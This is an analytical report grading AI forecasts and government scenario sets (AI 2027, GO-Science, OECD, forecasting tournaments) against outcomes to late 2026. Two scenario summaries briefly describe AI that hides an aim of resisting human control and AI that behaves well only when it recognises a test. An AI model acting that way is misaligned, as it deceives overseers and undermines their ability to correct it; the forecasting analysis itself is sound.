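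The year 2027 was close to the authors' mode, or single most likely year, which can be much earlier than the median. If an event has a 15% chance of happening each year until it does, the most likely year is the first, but the median falls in the fifth. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), when AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo's median date for human-level AI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The authors also thought progress during the scenario's 2027 could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower, so that year's events could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

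To grade a single path, the authors asked how quickly the world was moving along it. If some measure has the value $y$ at time $t$, their "pace of progress" multiplier is roughly

$$
m=\frac{\text{time the scenario took to reach } y}{\text{time that has really passed}}.
$$

OpenAI's valuation is a simple example. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in early April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company was worth $500 billion by June, two to three months later. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October, after six months, so the multiplier is between a third and a half, depending on the exact dates. Lifland puts it at 44% in a discussion on the newsletter Second Thoughts. He adds that within a few months valuations had roughly caught up with the scenario, which projected $1 trillion for April 2026.

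Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026. The pace of individual measures varied widely:

| Measure | In the scenario | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, from 72% | 74.5% | About 0.2, assuming a straight line |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly above 1 |
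| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
| Length of coding task AI completes 80% of the time | Published graph | Below the graph | 0.66 |
| The same measure | Typical run of the authors' model | Slightly above it | 1.04 |

The last two rows use the same results from METR. The graph published with AI 2027 contained an error and rose faster than the authors' model did. Progress was therefore a third slower than the graph predicted, but almost exactly as fast as the model predicted.

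The multiplier can also mislead when the starting point is uncertain. The authors' lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. Kokotajlo says this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how large the speed-up was in early 2025. By their revised estimates, the speed-up grew about as fast as they expected but from a lower level, so at the end of 2025 it was about where they had originally thought it was at the beginning of the scenario.

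The average also depends on how the predictions are weighted. According to a footnote in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, seven of the 15 were about computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't want these to dominate, so they averaged by category, which gave 58% to 66%. Weighting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

They then used the 65% pace to correct their dates. In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. They thought mid-2028 to mid-2030 more likely, because they expected growth in computing and staff to slow.

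In July 2026 they raised the overall pace to about 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%. Part of this rise may have come from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, which had done very badly, and the late-2025 predictions about computing. Dropping them was reasonable for tracking the speed of progress in 2026, but it means that the February and August figures aren't strictly comparable.

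By then revenue was well ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The scenario's revenue roughly triples each year, so it would have taken about six more months to reach $65 billion. Revenue had therefore made 23 months of the scenario's progress in 17 months, about 1.35 times the scenario's pace.

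The overall pace was 75% of the expected speed, but some measures barely moved and others overtook the scenario. A reader who slowed the whole scenario down by a quarter would still have been badly wrong about revenue.

### Events that have no pace

Some of the story's claims can't be late or early in this way, so a figure such as 75% speed doesn't apply to them. In the scenario, China's government begins nationalising AI research in mid-2026, and nearly half of the country's AI computing goes to a group led by one company. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead call this section "more of a miss", and Nardo points out that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with each other.

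AI 2027 gave one range about competition, placing OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind it. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the real lead among American companies at zero to two months, which is below that range. The scenario was closer on the gap between American and Chinese models, which it put at six months and one index put at about four.

AI 2027 was more accurate about the supply of computing, as *What 2026 Looks Like* had been about technology. Its *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 460,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024 and that the leading company's computing would grow 3.4 times a year, which implies 1.56 million a year later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates 1.7 million. Dean forecast that the world's computing would grow 2.25 times a year. Epoch AI's *Estimating the Costs of AI Chip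 Production* gives an average of 3.3 since 2022, but that includes the rapid growth before the forecast. Dean mostly gave single figures rather than ranges, so coverage can't be calculated.

### The ranges published beside the story

AI 2027 did include probability distributions, in supplements that far fewer people discussed. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicted when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but far faster and more cheaply. Lifland and Jurkovic also asked three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch for their predictions.

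| Forecaster | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| FutureSearch | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

No company had announced such a system by early December 2026, so none of these forecasts has missed. They have passed only an early test, since each forecaster had given about a 10% chance of such a system by then. Two of the ranges extend beyond 2050 and would be very hard to prove wrong. When a critic in *Comments on AI 2027* objected to the growth rates assumed after 2028, Lifland replied that changing them would hardly affect his median and that his 90th percentile was already later than 2050.

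One input to the forecast is easier to test. In March 2025 the best AI could complete 15-minute coding tasks 80% of the time, and Lifland and Jurkovic gave an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months for how long that figure would take to double. METR's figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for the Mythos preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, amounts to 3.6 doublings in about 13 months, or one every 3.6 months. On the lognormal curve that the authors used, this is at about the 30th percentile, comfortably inside the range and somewhat faster than the median. (METR changed its set of tasks in between, so the two measurements aren't perfectly comparable.)

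Another input was the date when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks that was also in the AI 2025 survey. Lifland and FutureSearch gave an 80% range from September 2025 to the start of 2031, while Jurkovic's ended on 1 November 2026. The best score in Epoch AI's review of 2025 was about 1.13, so AI did not reach 1.5 before the ranges began. Jurkovic's range has now ended, and nobody seems to have published a score of 1.5. But the newest models might well reach it if tested, so counting this as a clear miss would be unfair.

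Unlike Cotra, Lifland and Jurkovic put ranges on most of their inputs. Lifland's range for the length of task that a superhuman coder must manage ran from one month to 1,200 years. Even so, the results were fragile. In May 2025, a month after publication, criticism led Lifland to revise both of his models. One model's median moved from 2027 to 2029 and its 90th percentile from 2039 to 2052. The other model's median moved from 2028 to 2030. A programming error found later had shifted one model's median by about nine months. Ranges on a model's inputs don't cover mistakes in the model. Lifland had allowed for mistakes by making his overall forecast later than either model's, and he has since said he was glad he did.

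Kokotajlo's forecasts have also moved in both directions. His median for human-level AI went from 2028 at publication to the end of 2030 by January 2026. Between January and April, his median for the full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Reversals like this are more consistent with honest ranges than a long drift in one direction would be.

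### Combining a fast story with slow forecasts

AI 2027 was usually too fast and most other forecasts were too slow, so a range between them would have contained several of the actual outcomes. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the scenario had AI scoring 65% by mid-2025, while the median respondent to the AI 2025 survey expected 60% by the end of the year. AI passed 65% in the autumn and finished the year at 72.6%, later than the scenario and ahead of the survey. METR's 80% time horizon was behind the scenario's published graph in February 2026, but by spring it had reached the roughly three hours that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected at the end of the year. Training runs are a looser example. The largest were probably smaller than the scenario's, but they cost much more than superforecasters had expected in 2022.

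The same approach fails on other questions. Revenue grew faster than either the scenario or the survey respondents expected. Both overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's top problem.

Even the successes deserve little credit, because once an outcome is known, it is easy to find two forecasts that surround it. Suppose each forecaster's central guess is equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others. Two guesses chosen in advance will surround the outcome half the time. With eight guesses to choose from afterwards, the chance that at least one pair surrounds it is 1 − 2/2⁸, or more than 99%. Real forecasters share many of their errors, which lowers the chance, but there are also far more than eight AI forecasts to choose from.

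People scoring a forecast can even choose between versions of it. METR's results were slightly ahead of AI 2027 when compared with its model instead of its faulty graph, and the time horizon was no longer between the fast forecast and the slow one.

A pair of forecasts fixed in advance would be a fairer test, and AI 2027 was published with one. The scenario has a superhuman coder in March 2027, and the median of the FutureSearch forecasts published with it was 2033. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* (2025), FutureSearch explained that it had added about a year to its model's date because governments might intervene, leading labs might stumble, or companies might not prioritize such a system. If a superhuman coder arrives between March 2027 and 2033, the pair will have contained the outcome. But nobody said how likely an arrival in that range was, so an arrival in 2035 would be hard to count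 as a failure.

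## Sets of scenarios from governments and institutions

*AI 2027* told one story in detail, but governments usually commission several scenarios so that officials can test a policy against each. In 2023 the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which gives ministers scientific advice, prepared five scenarios for AI in 2030 to inform that November's international summit on AI safety. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) contains all five and scores each on five variables.

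### Five futures for 2030

GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts and grouped 27 uncertainties into the five variables. For each variable it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which allows 2⁵ = 32 combinations. It discarded those that seemed incoherent or especially implausible, and experts voted on the remaining 13 to pick five that were diverse and interesting.

The scores run from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A high score for access means open models and small developers flourish, and a low one means a few large firms control the technology.

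| Scenario | What happens by 2030 | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open-source developers build autonomous agents; discoveries, accidents and attacks follow | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Firms replace workers with capable but narrow systems | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems compete, and fraud and fakes spread | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
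| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A big firm launches an apparent human-level AI that nobody can fully test | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | Progress is slow, errors persist and investors leave | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

GO-Science called both extremes of each variable plausible, but it did not claim that the five scenarios together covered everything between them. It left out largely favourable futures and any new UK government policy, because it wanted each scenario to give policymakers problems to solve. It said that the scenarios were not predictions and that the real future would probably contain elements of all five.

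### How the five scenarios stood in late 2026

The scenarios describe 2030, so every result in this table is an interim one.

| Variable | Range across the five scenarios | Position in late 2026 | Interim result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of capability | From error-prone assistants to an apparent human-level AI | Agents complete many software tasks that take a person a day | Inside |
| Mathematics and research | Discoveries in medicine and materials; nothing on mathematics | AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics | Too vague to tell |
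| Ownership and access | Control by a few firms, or open models at the frontier | A few firms lead, with open models some months behind | Inside, but between scenarios |
| Company revenue | No figures | OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion a year combined in July | Too vague to tell |
| Use | Low to very high | About one UK firm in four uses AI | Inside |
| Jobs | From most jobs unaffected to a net fall in employment | No large overall effect | Inside |
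| Safety | Very poor to very good | Developers cannot reliably ensure that models act as intended | Too vague to tell |
| Geopolitics | Weak to middling cooperation | Rivalry between the US and China, with controls on chip exports | Inside |

No outcome so far is clearly outside the set, but AI has already progressed beyond the slowest scenario, AI Disappoints. In that scenario, AI still struggles with complex reasoning and high-quality video in 2030, and only organisations that have overcome practical barriers use semi-autonomous agents. GO-Science replaced the whole set in June 2026. The new version, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI could complete about half the time had risen from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

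Events normally rule out the lowest scenario in a set as time passes. GO-Science gave no probability for this one, so we can't tell whether it was ruled out too soon. Its early failure wouldn't count against GO-Science if they had thought it 10% likely, but a probability of 60% would mean they had badly underestimated AI.

The research row is marked vague because the set of five narratives allows for AI discoveries in general but never mentions mathematics, the field where they came fastest. Unpredictable Advanced AI describes new vaccines and energy-storage materials in the late 2020s, and Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge describes a medical breakthrough in 2025. A reader would have expected AI to change biology and materials science first, but the clearest breakthroughs by late 2026 were mathematical proofs, including solutions to two Millennium Prize problems.

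Revenue is a worse gap, since the scenarios contain nothing to compare actual revenue with. AI Disappoints includes a wave of bankruptcies and investors pulling out, which hasn't happened, but the other four are equally compatible with AI companies earning $10 billion or $500 billion a year. When superforecasters and survey respondents named figures that were too low, others could at least measure the error.

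The scenarios cover such a wide range of outcomes for jobs that the actual result was unlikely to fall outside it. Most jobs are unaffected in AI Disappoints, net losses are limited in Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, and total employment falls in AI Disrupts the Workforce. By mid-2026, GO-Science saw signs of a sharper slowdown in hiring for entry-level jobs and jobs exposed to AI, but little good evidence that AI was the cause. That is compatible with several of the scenarios, and the large disruption in AI Disrupts the Workforce could still come by 2030.

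The safety scores are too subjective to test. Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge scored 4 out of 5 in 2023, although evaluators in that scenario can't tell whether the AI is safe or only behaves well because it recognises a test. In 2026 GO-Science gave the scenario's successor a 1, partly because it thought the lower score better reflected the scenario's themes.

### Why a near match is weak evidence

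The five scenarios cover the whole scale from 1 to 5 on capability, access and safety, so any outcome on those three would pass the span test. The only scores outside the scenarios' ranges are a 1 for use and a 4 or 5 for global cooperation.

Matching a whole combination of outcomes is harder. Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge comes closest so far, with rapid AI progress, wide use, limited job losses and slow progress on cooperation. But open models in that scenario are far behind the leading ones, whereas GO-Science put the real gap at about three months in 2026. Each scenario scores either 1 or 5 on access, so none describes a world where a few firms lead and anyone can download a model nearly as good a few months later.

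A match on four of the five variables would be easy to get by chance. If we reduce every score to "high" or "low", between 16 and 22 of the 32 possible combinations agree with at least one scenario on four or more variables, depending on whether we round scores of 3 up or down. An outcome picked at random would therefore have at least an even chance of matching a scenario this closely.

### The turning points for 2025

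Each scenario also came with events in 2025 that might lead to it, 15 in all, which can already be checked. At least two happened. In AI "Wild West", cheap and capable AI services from authoritarian states go on sale around the world, and China's DeepSeek released such a system in January 2025. In Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, competition between the leading labs speeds up progress, and this happened too. The same scenario includes a "major architectural breakthrough" that ends worries about the limits of scaling. Models that reason at length before answering had a similar effect, although they came more from new training methods than from a new architecture.

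Several other events in the scenarios did not happen. In AI Disappoints, a financial crisis follows after investors pull out of AI, but outside funding for AI companies grew by over 200% in 2025, according to GO-Science. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, war cuts off a key manufacturer's supply of advanced chips. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, companies turn away from general-purpose models towards narrow ones.

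Most of the events were not meant to occur together, so a low overall score does not mean the scenarios failed. The problem is that the events that did occur came from scenarios with very different futures. At the end of 2025, an official using the turning points as warning signs would have seen evidence both for moderately capable AI that anyone can run and for extremely capable AI that one company controls.

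### How the range moved in 2026

GO-Science's new set has six variables, because it now separates the effect on jobs from the level of use. Its five scenarios follow three paths for capability:

- *Progress slows.* AI outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks. In Slow Burn the effects are modest, while in Open Frontier cheap open models spread both benefits and attacks.
- *Progress continues.* AI matches most people at most mental tasks. Workers adapt in Augmented Growth and lose their jobs in large numbers in Transformation Economy.
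- *Progress takes off.* In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks and hides its aim of resisting human control.

GO-Science says it replaced AI Disappoints with Slow Burn because AI is now unlikely to "conclusively disappoint". Even the lowest capability score in the new set represents AI substantially better than that of mid-2026. The top of the range also rose. In 2023, GO-Science left superintelligence out of its five scenarios, treating it as a "wildcard" that was possible but unlikely by 2030. The new Take-Off scenario stops just short of superintelligence as GO-Science defined it then, which was AI that exceeds all humans at all mental tasks.

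In mathematics, AI has arguably already passed the new lower limit. In the two slow scenarios, AI in 2030 helps with scientific advances but produces few novel insights and cannot drive breakthroughs on its own. GO-Science lists software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation among the areas where AI beats experts in these scenarios, and adds mathematics only on the middle path. The two Millennium solutions came within six months of the set's publication, four years before 2030. The slow scenarios could still be right about negotiation, long-term strategy and other work where answers can't be checked automatically.

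The middle path may also be slower than the current trends that GO-Science says it continues. By 2030 in this scenario, AI completes tasks that could take a person "a month or longer". A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings from 12 hours. At the doubling time of about seven months that GO-Science cites, AI would reach month-long tasks in spring 2028 and tasks of nearly two working years by the end of 2030. The rise from 4 minutes to 12 hours was faster, with a doubling about every three months. At that rate, AI would reach month-long tasks by early 2027.

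Two-year tasks would still fit the scenario because it says "or longer", but someone who planned for month-long tasks would not be ready for them. GO-Science does warn that its scenarios don't extrapolate from a single benchmark and that METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. That difference is a good reason to expect slower progress at most jobs, though less so for software, which METR measures directly.

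### From stalled to accelerated

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, presents four scenarios in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). They are based on recent trends, expert opinion and the OECD's own indicators of AI capability. They differ mainly in the pace of AI progress, which the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* describes as ranging "from stalled to accelerated development". Because the scenarios are a baseline for studying AI's effects, they make fewer checkable claims about revenue, jobs or geopolitics than GO-Science's do.

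The OECD published them in February 2026, and the pace since then is inside the range. It could hardly be anywhere else, because progress must stall, accelerate or do something in between. A stall that began soon after publication would be hard to reconcile with the year's results in mathematics, but one could still begin in 2027. The capability indicators may allow a stricter test in 2030, if each scenario specifies a level that AI would either have reached or not. (The two institutions' sets aren't fully independent, since Hobbs was among the outside experts who helped GO-Science with its 2026 version.)

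*The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, covers an even wider range. Its five scenarios run from a new "AI winter", a period when funding and interest collapse, to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. Almost any speed of progress fits between those two, so including the actual speed would count in the report's favour only if it had made a narrower claim, such as that one of the extremes was very unlikely.

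GO-Science's sets do better on this narrowness test. None of the original five scenarios allows for strong global cooperation, a largely benign outcome or superintelligence by 2030, all of which informed people could imagine in 2023. The 2026 set excludes a complete halt in progress. Events could therefore fall outside the sets, although GO-Science made some of these exclusions for convenience and did not consider a benign future implausible.

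### How climate researchers check their scenarios

Scenarios are much easier to check when they contain numbers. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions but gave them no probabilities. Like GO-Science, it left out new policies aimed at the problem. Researchers could later compare six illustrative scenarios with actual global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry.

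| Year | Range of the six scenarios, billion tonnes of carbon | Actual emissions | Position in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 8.0 to 9.7 | About 9.1 | About two-thirds of the way up |
| 2020 | 9.0 to 12.1 | About 9.5 | Near the bottom |

Both outcomes fell within the range, which was narrow enough to make this a meaningful test. Emissions in 2000 were a little under 7 billion tonnes, so a forecast of no change would have fallen below the range in both years.

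Whether the scenarios contained the outcome depends on whether researchers measure the growth rate of emissions or their level. In 2007 Michael Raupach and colleagues reported that emissions had grown by more than 3% a year from 2000 to 2004, faster than in even the most fossil-fuel-intensive scenario. The level in 2010 was still within the scenarios' range. Emissions were low in that range in 2020 partly because of the pandemic, which none of the scenarios included.

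GO-Science could allow a similar check by attaching figures to its variables, as its 2026 set already does for a few. In the Augmented Growth scenario, about half of businesses have adopted AI, while in Slow Burn only a small proportion have successfully integrated it. With a fixed definition of adoption, a survey in 2030 could distinguish the two scenarios.

### The case for scenarios without probabilities

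Scenario planners reply that scenarios are meant for preparation, so scoring them misses their purpose. GO-Science argues that AI involves "deep uncertainty", where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and that calculating probabilities can't remove it. Without knowing which scenario is likely, officials can still ask whether a policy would work in each one, or start from a desirable future and work backwards to the steps that would lead there.

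This is a fair defence of using scenarios to find weaknesses in a plan. It also explains why a scenario can be useful without coming true. GO-Science leaves out new UK policy, so the government could read about mass unemployment in a scenario and then prevent it.

The defence is weaker once officials have to choose between precautions. A hospital with money for either a generator or a flood wall needs some idea of whether a power cut or a flood is more likely. The UK's health department faced a similar choice when it adapted the 2026 scenarios. It assumed high AI capability and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, dropping the two scenarios in which progress slows. That may have been sensible, because the other three put more pressure on the health service. But the department had to decide which futures to focus on with far less expertise in AI than the scenario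 writers had.

If the scenarios are meant to help departments prepare, they should be judged by whether departments made better decisions. GO-Science says departments have used the scenarios widely and regularly ask for them, which shows that officials find them helpful. Stronger evidence would be a case where a department tested a policy against the 2023 scenarios and changed it, and the new version worked better than the original would have once cheap Chinese models or day-long autonomous tasks arrived.

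## How often the ranges held, and where they failed

Because the forecasts differ so much in what they covered and how they stated uncertainty, the table compares them side by side, including those that gave no probabilities. "Fast" means progress was faster than forecast, and "slow" means it was slower. A cell is blank where the forecasters gave no range or nobody has published enough to make a count.

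| Exercise | Made | Horizon | Stated range | Outcomes | Inside | Direction of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, tasks past their 90% date | 2016 | 5 to 10 years | 80% | 9 | 5 to 8 | Slow |
| Metaculus tournament | 2019 | Mostly up to 2 years | Full distribution | 69 | | Fast on benchmarks, slow on computing and papers |
| Bio Anchors, growth of effective compute | 2020 | 5 years | | 1 | | Fast |
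| *What 2026 Looks Like* | 2021 | 5 years | | | | Slow on propaganda and persuasion |
| Hypermind contest, first round | 2021 | 1 year | 90% | 4 | 2 | Fast |
| Hypermind contest, second round | 2022 | 1 year | 90% | 2 | 1 | Fast |
| Steinhardt's own forecasts | 2022 | 1 year | 80% | 2 | 2 | |
| 2022 tournament, experts on AI | 2022 | 2 to 3 years | 90% | 4 | 4 | |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters on AI | 2022 | 2 to 3 years | 90% | 4 | 3 | Fast |
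| 2022 tournament, superforecasters on computing price and training cost | 2022 | 2 years | 90% | 2 | 0 | Fast |
| 2022 tournament, hydrogen and carbon capture | 2022 | 2 years | | 2 | | Slow |
| GO-Science scenarios, interim | 2023 | 7 years | | 5 | 5 | |
| Archived Metaculus dates | 2024 to 2025 | Open-ended | 50% | 4 | 2 so far | Fast |
| AI 2025 survey, aggregate | 2024 to 2025 | 1 year | 80% | 7 | 7 | |
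| LEAP experts, FrontierMath at end of 2025 | 2025 | Half a year | 50% | 1 | 1 | |
| LEAP experts, FrontierMath at end of 2027 | 2025 | 2½ years | 50% | 1 | 0 | Fast |
| AI 2027 supplement, doubling time of coding tasks | 2025 | 1 year | 80% | 1 | 1 | |

The AI Impacts row counts only late arrivals, and its higher figure applies if "feasible" includes things that no lab has tried to do.

Combining these rows into one hit rate would be a mistake, because the ranges are meant to have different levels of coverage and there is no correct value to compare the combined rate with. The rows also overlap, because the experts and superforecasters of 2022 predicted the same four AI outcomes and the MATH benchmark appears in five rows. In a total, the seven hits from the AI 2025 survey would obscure the failures at longer horizons. A robot that still can't fold laundry quickly would also count as the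 same kind of error as a mathematics score that was reached years earlier than forecast.

### Fast on benchmarks, mixed elsewhere

Whenever a result on a language or mathematics benchmark fell outside the forecast range, progress had been faster than forecast. Most results were also above the median forecast. Medians are easier to combine than ranges because half of all outcomes should exceed the median in any exercise. Hypermind's first round, the 2022 tournament and the AI 2025 survey together asked for forecasts of 12 benchmark scores on fixed dates. Ten of the results were above the median, using the superforecasters' figures for the tournament. If the questions were independent and each result had an even chance of exceeding the median, ten or more would do so about 2% of the time. Two of the ten, FrontierMath and RE-Bench in 2025, were so close to the median that they hardly count.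 Without them, eight of ten results were above the median, and the probability of eight or more is about 5%. The evidence is weaker still because the questions were related.

ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with the accuracy of a group of superforecasters in 2024, may be another case. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, from Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, gives the LEAP panel's median dates for AI to beat that group: 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably drawn level with the group, though not that it had beaten it. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human baseline dates from a single exercise in 2024 and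 that the statistical method for comparing it with newer AI forecasts becomes less reliable each month. The baseline's age matters less for scoring the panel, whose members were predicting when AI would beat that same baseline, than for claiming that AI now equals the best human forecasters. But an unreliable comparison could still make the result look earlier than it was.

Some benchmark scores came in below the median forecast, including those on SWE-bench Verified and adversarial images, and the 2023 MATH score forecast on Metaculus. Prieto mentions a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected too much progress. Some individuals were clearly too optimistic. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which it rates mostly false, and Aidan McLau's 60%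 chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. According to Todd, company leaders were usually a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

The areas that moved more slowly than forecast are more varied. Robots and computer games lagged behind the forecasts in the 2016 survey, as did hydrogen and carbon capture in the 2022 tournament and public concern about AI in the AI 2025 survey. Computing power and the number of papers grew less than forecast in the 2019 tournament, though the superforecasters of 2022 underestimated computing hardware. Among economic measures, AI companies' revenue and spending on training ran well ahead of forecasts, while most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by 2026.

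### One year ahead, and further

Forecast horizons are hard to compare across exercises because different people forecast different things in different years. The cleanest comparison is one panel answering one question for several dates. LEAP's experts gave a range for FrontierMath that contained the score at the end of 2025, but their range for 2027 had already failed by September 2026. Hypermind's forecasters missed the MATH score in the first year, and by the second year AI had passed roughly 60%, the top of their forecast for 2025.

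The main evidence against this is Prieto's analysis of the 2019 tournament, which found no relation between a forecast's score and the time from closing to resolution. The 95% interval for the effect was −0.002 to 0.002. If Prieto measured time in days, as seems likely, that interval doesn't rule out a loss of about 0.7 points for each extra year, which is as large as the tournament's average score.

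One-year forecasts haven't been reliably good either. They did well for MATH in 2023 and for 2025, when the AI 2025 survey's median was off by an average of 10 points on the four benchmarks scored in percentages. They did badly for MATH in 2022, and the panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon for the end of 2026 were nearly out of date before the survey closed. In both good cases, most people had forecast just after a jump in AI performance. Minerva's MATH score was a few weeks old in July 2022, and most respondents to the AI 2025 survey answered after OpenAI announced o3. Recent information seems to have helped at least as much as a short horizon, but it didn't always help enough, since Hypermind's July 2022 median for MMLU was still 14 points too low.

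### Percentage points on an S-shaped curve

Scores on a benchmark often follow an S-shaped curve, slow near 0%, fast in the middle and slow again near 100%. Todd has admitted to overlooking this. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, and much larger than one from 10% to 12%:

$$
\ln\frac{4}{2}=\ln\frac{20}{10}=\ln 2\approx 0.69,\qquad \ln\frac{12}{10}\approx 0.18 .
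$$

A score can't keep doubling past 50%, so the ratio of right answers to wrong ones is a better measure for the whole curve. At 2%, that ratio is 1 to 49. If it doubles at regular intervals, the percentage score goes 2, 4, 8, 14, 25, 40, 57, 72, 84, 91. The first four doublings add 23 points and the next four add 59, although the ratio grows at the same pace throughout. Someone who saw only the first four doublings and projected the same gain in percentage points would forecast far too low a score.

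This accounts for part of the 2022 miss on MATH. The record started at 6.9%, the median forecast was 12.7% and the result was 50.3%. The actual gain was seven and a half times the expected one in percentage points. Measured by the ratio of right to wrong answers, forecasters expected one doubling and got almost four. The ratio is the right scale and roughly halves the error, but a range drawn on it would still have needed to be very wide to include the outcome.

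Assuming that progress follows an S-curve can also lead forecasters to expect too much, as it did with SWE-bench Verified in the AI 2025 survey. Other respondents ignored the ceiling on RE-Bench, where Epoch AI found some forecasts above 1.82, the highest average score possible based on the information in the survey.

The choice of scale also affects how much a range should widen with time. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* uses data on solar power up to 2009 to project a cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 it projects 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The typical error grows from a factor of two to a factor of about five in that decade.

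LEAP's ranges widened far less. At the top of the experts' FrontierMath range for 2025, the ratio of right to wrong answers was 1.5 times the ratio at the median. For 2027, about five times as far ahead, it was only 1.9 times the ratio at the median. If errors accumulate like a random walk, the logarithm of that multiple should grow with the square root of time, which would have put the top of the 2027 range at about 76% instead of 70%. If forecasters are unsure of the pace of progress, the logarithm should grow in proportion to time, which would have put the top at about 92%, close to the 94% that AI reached. The second assumption seems more accurate for AI, where people disagree mainly about how fast progress will be.

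### Old trends and sudden jumps

The median LEAP expert expected FrontierMath scores to rise by 12 points in the second half of 2025 and then by only 24 points over the next two years. That is a sharp slowdown even in percentage points, so the scale can't be the whole explanation. Todd tends to forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, which reflects a similar expectation.

A forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one is reasonable as a median, but the range has to include both. Suppose some ability doubles every seven months on the old trend and every four on the new one. After 18 months it has grown about 6-fold on the old trend or 23-fold on the new one. The halfway forecast is about 12-fold, and a range of 9 to 15 around it would miss in both cases.

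Expecting a slowdown is sometimes right. Steinhardt assumed in 2022 that progress on MATH would continue at 60% of its recent pace, and the result was within two points of that projection.

Sudden jumps are harder to forecast because they don't show up in the earlier trend. In 2021 the forecasters had almost no evidence about MATH. A commenter on *AI forecasting one year in* recalled that the only results at the time came from GPT-2 with extra training and from GPT-3 shown a few examples, without the step-by-step reasoning that later raised the scores. Todd gave only a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

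The jump in mathematical ability moved the Olympiad, FrontierMath, Putnam and Millennium questions together. But not every surprise had a shared cause. Prieto looked at the ten biggest misses in the 2019 tournament, which ranged from computing power to image benchmarks, and saw nothing that linked them. None seemed to result from a paper that appeared just before the deadline.

A forecast range should allow for sudden jumps in progress, so a jump doesn't excuse a miss. If each year has a one-in-five chance of an advance large enough to break the trend, the chance of at least one such advance over four years is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. A four-year "90%" range that covers only steady progress would then fail more often than not. This may best explain why some long-term forecasts did so badly while forecasts made just after a jump did well.

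### How overconfident people usually are

Psychologists have studied stated ranges for decades, mostly with questions whose answers are already known. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reports that people's 90% ranges typically contain the truth 30% to 60% of the time. Training has improved this only modestly.

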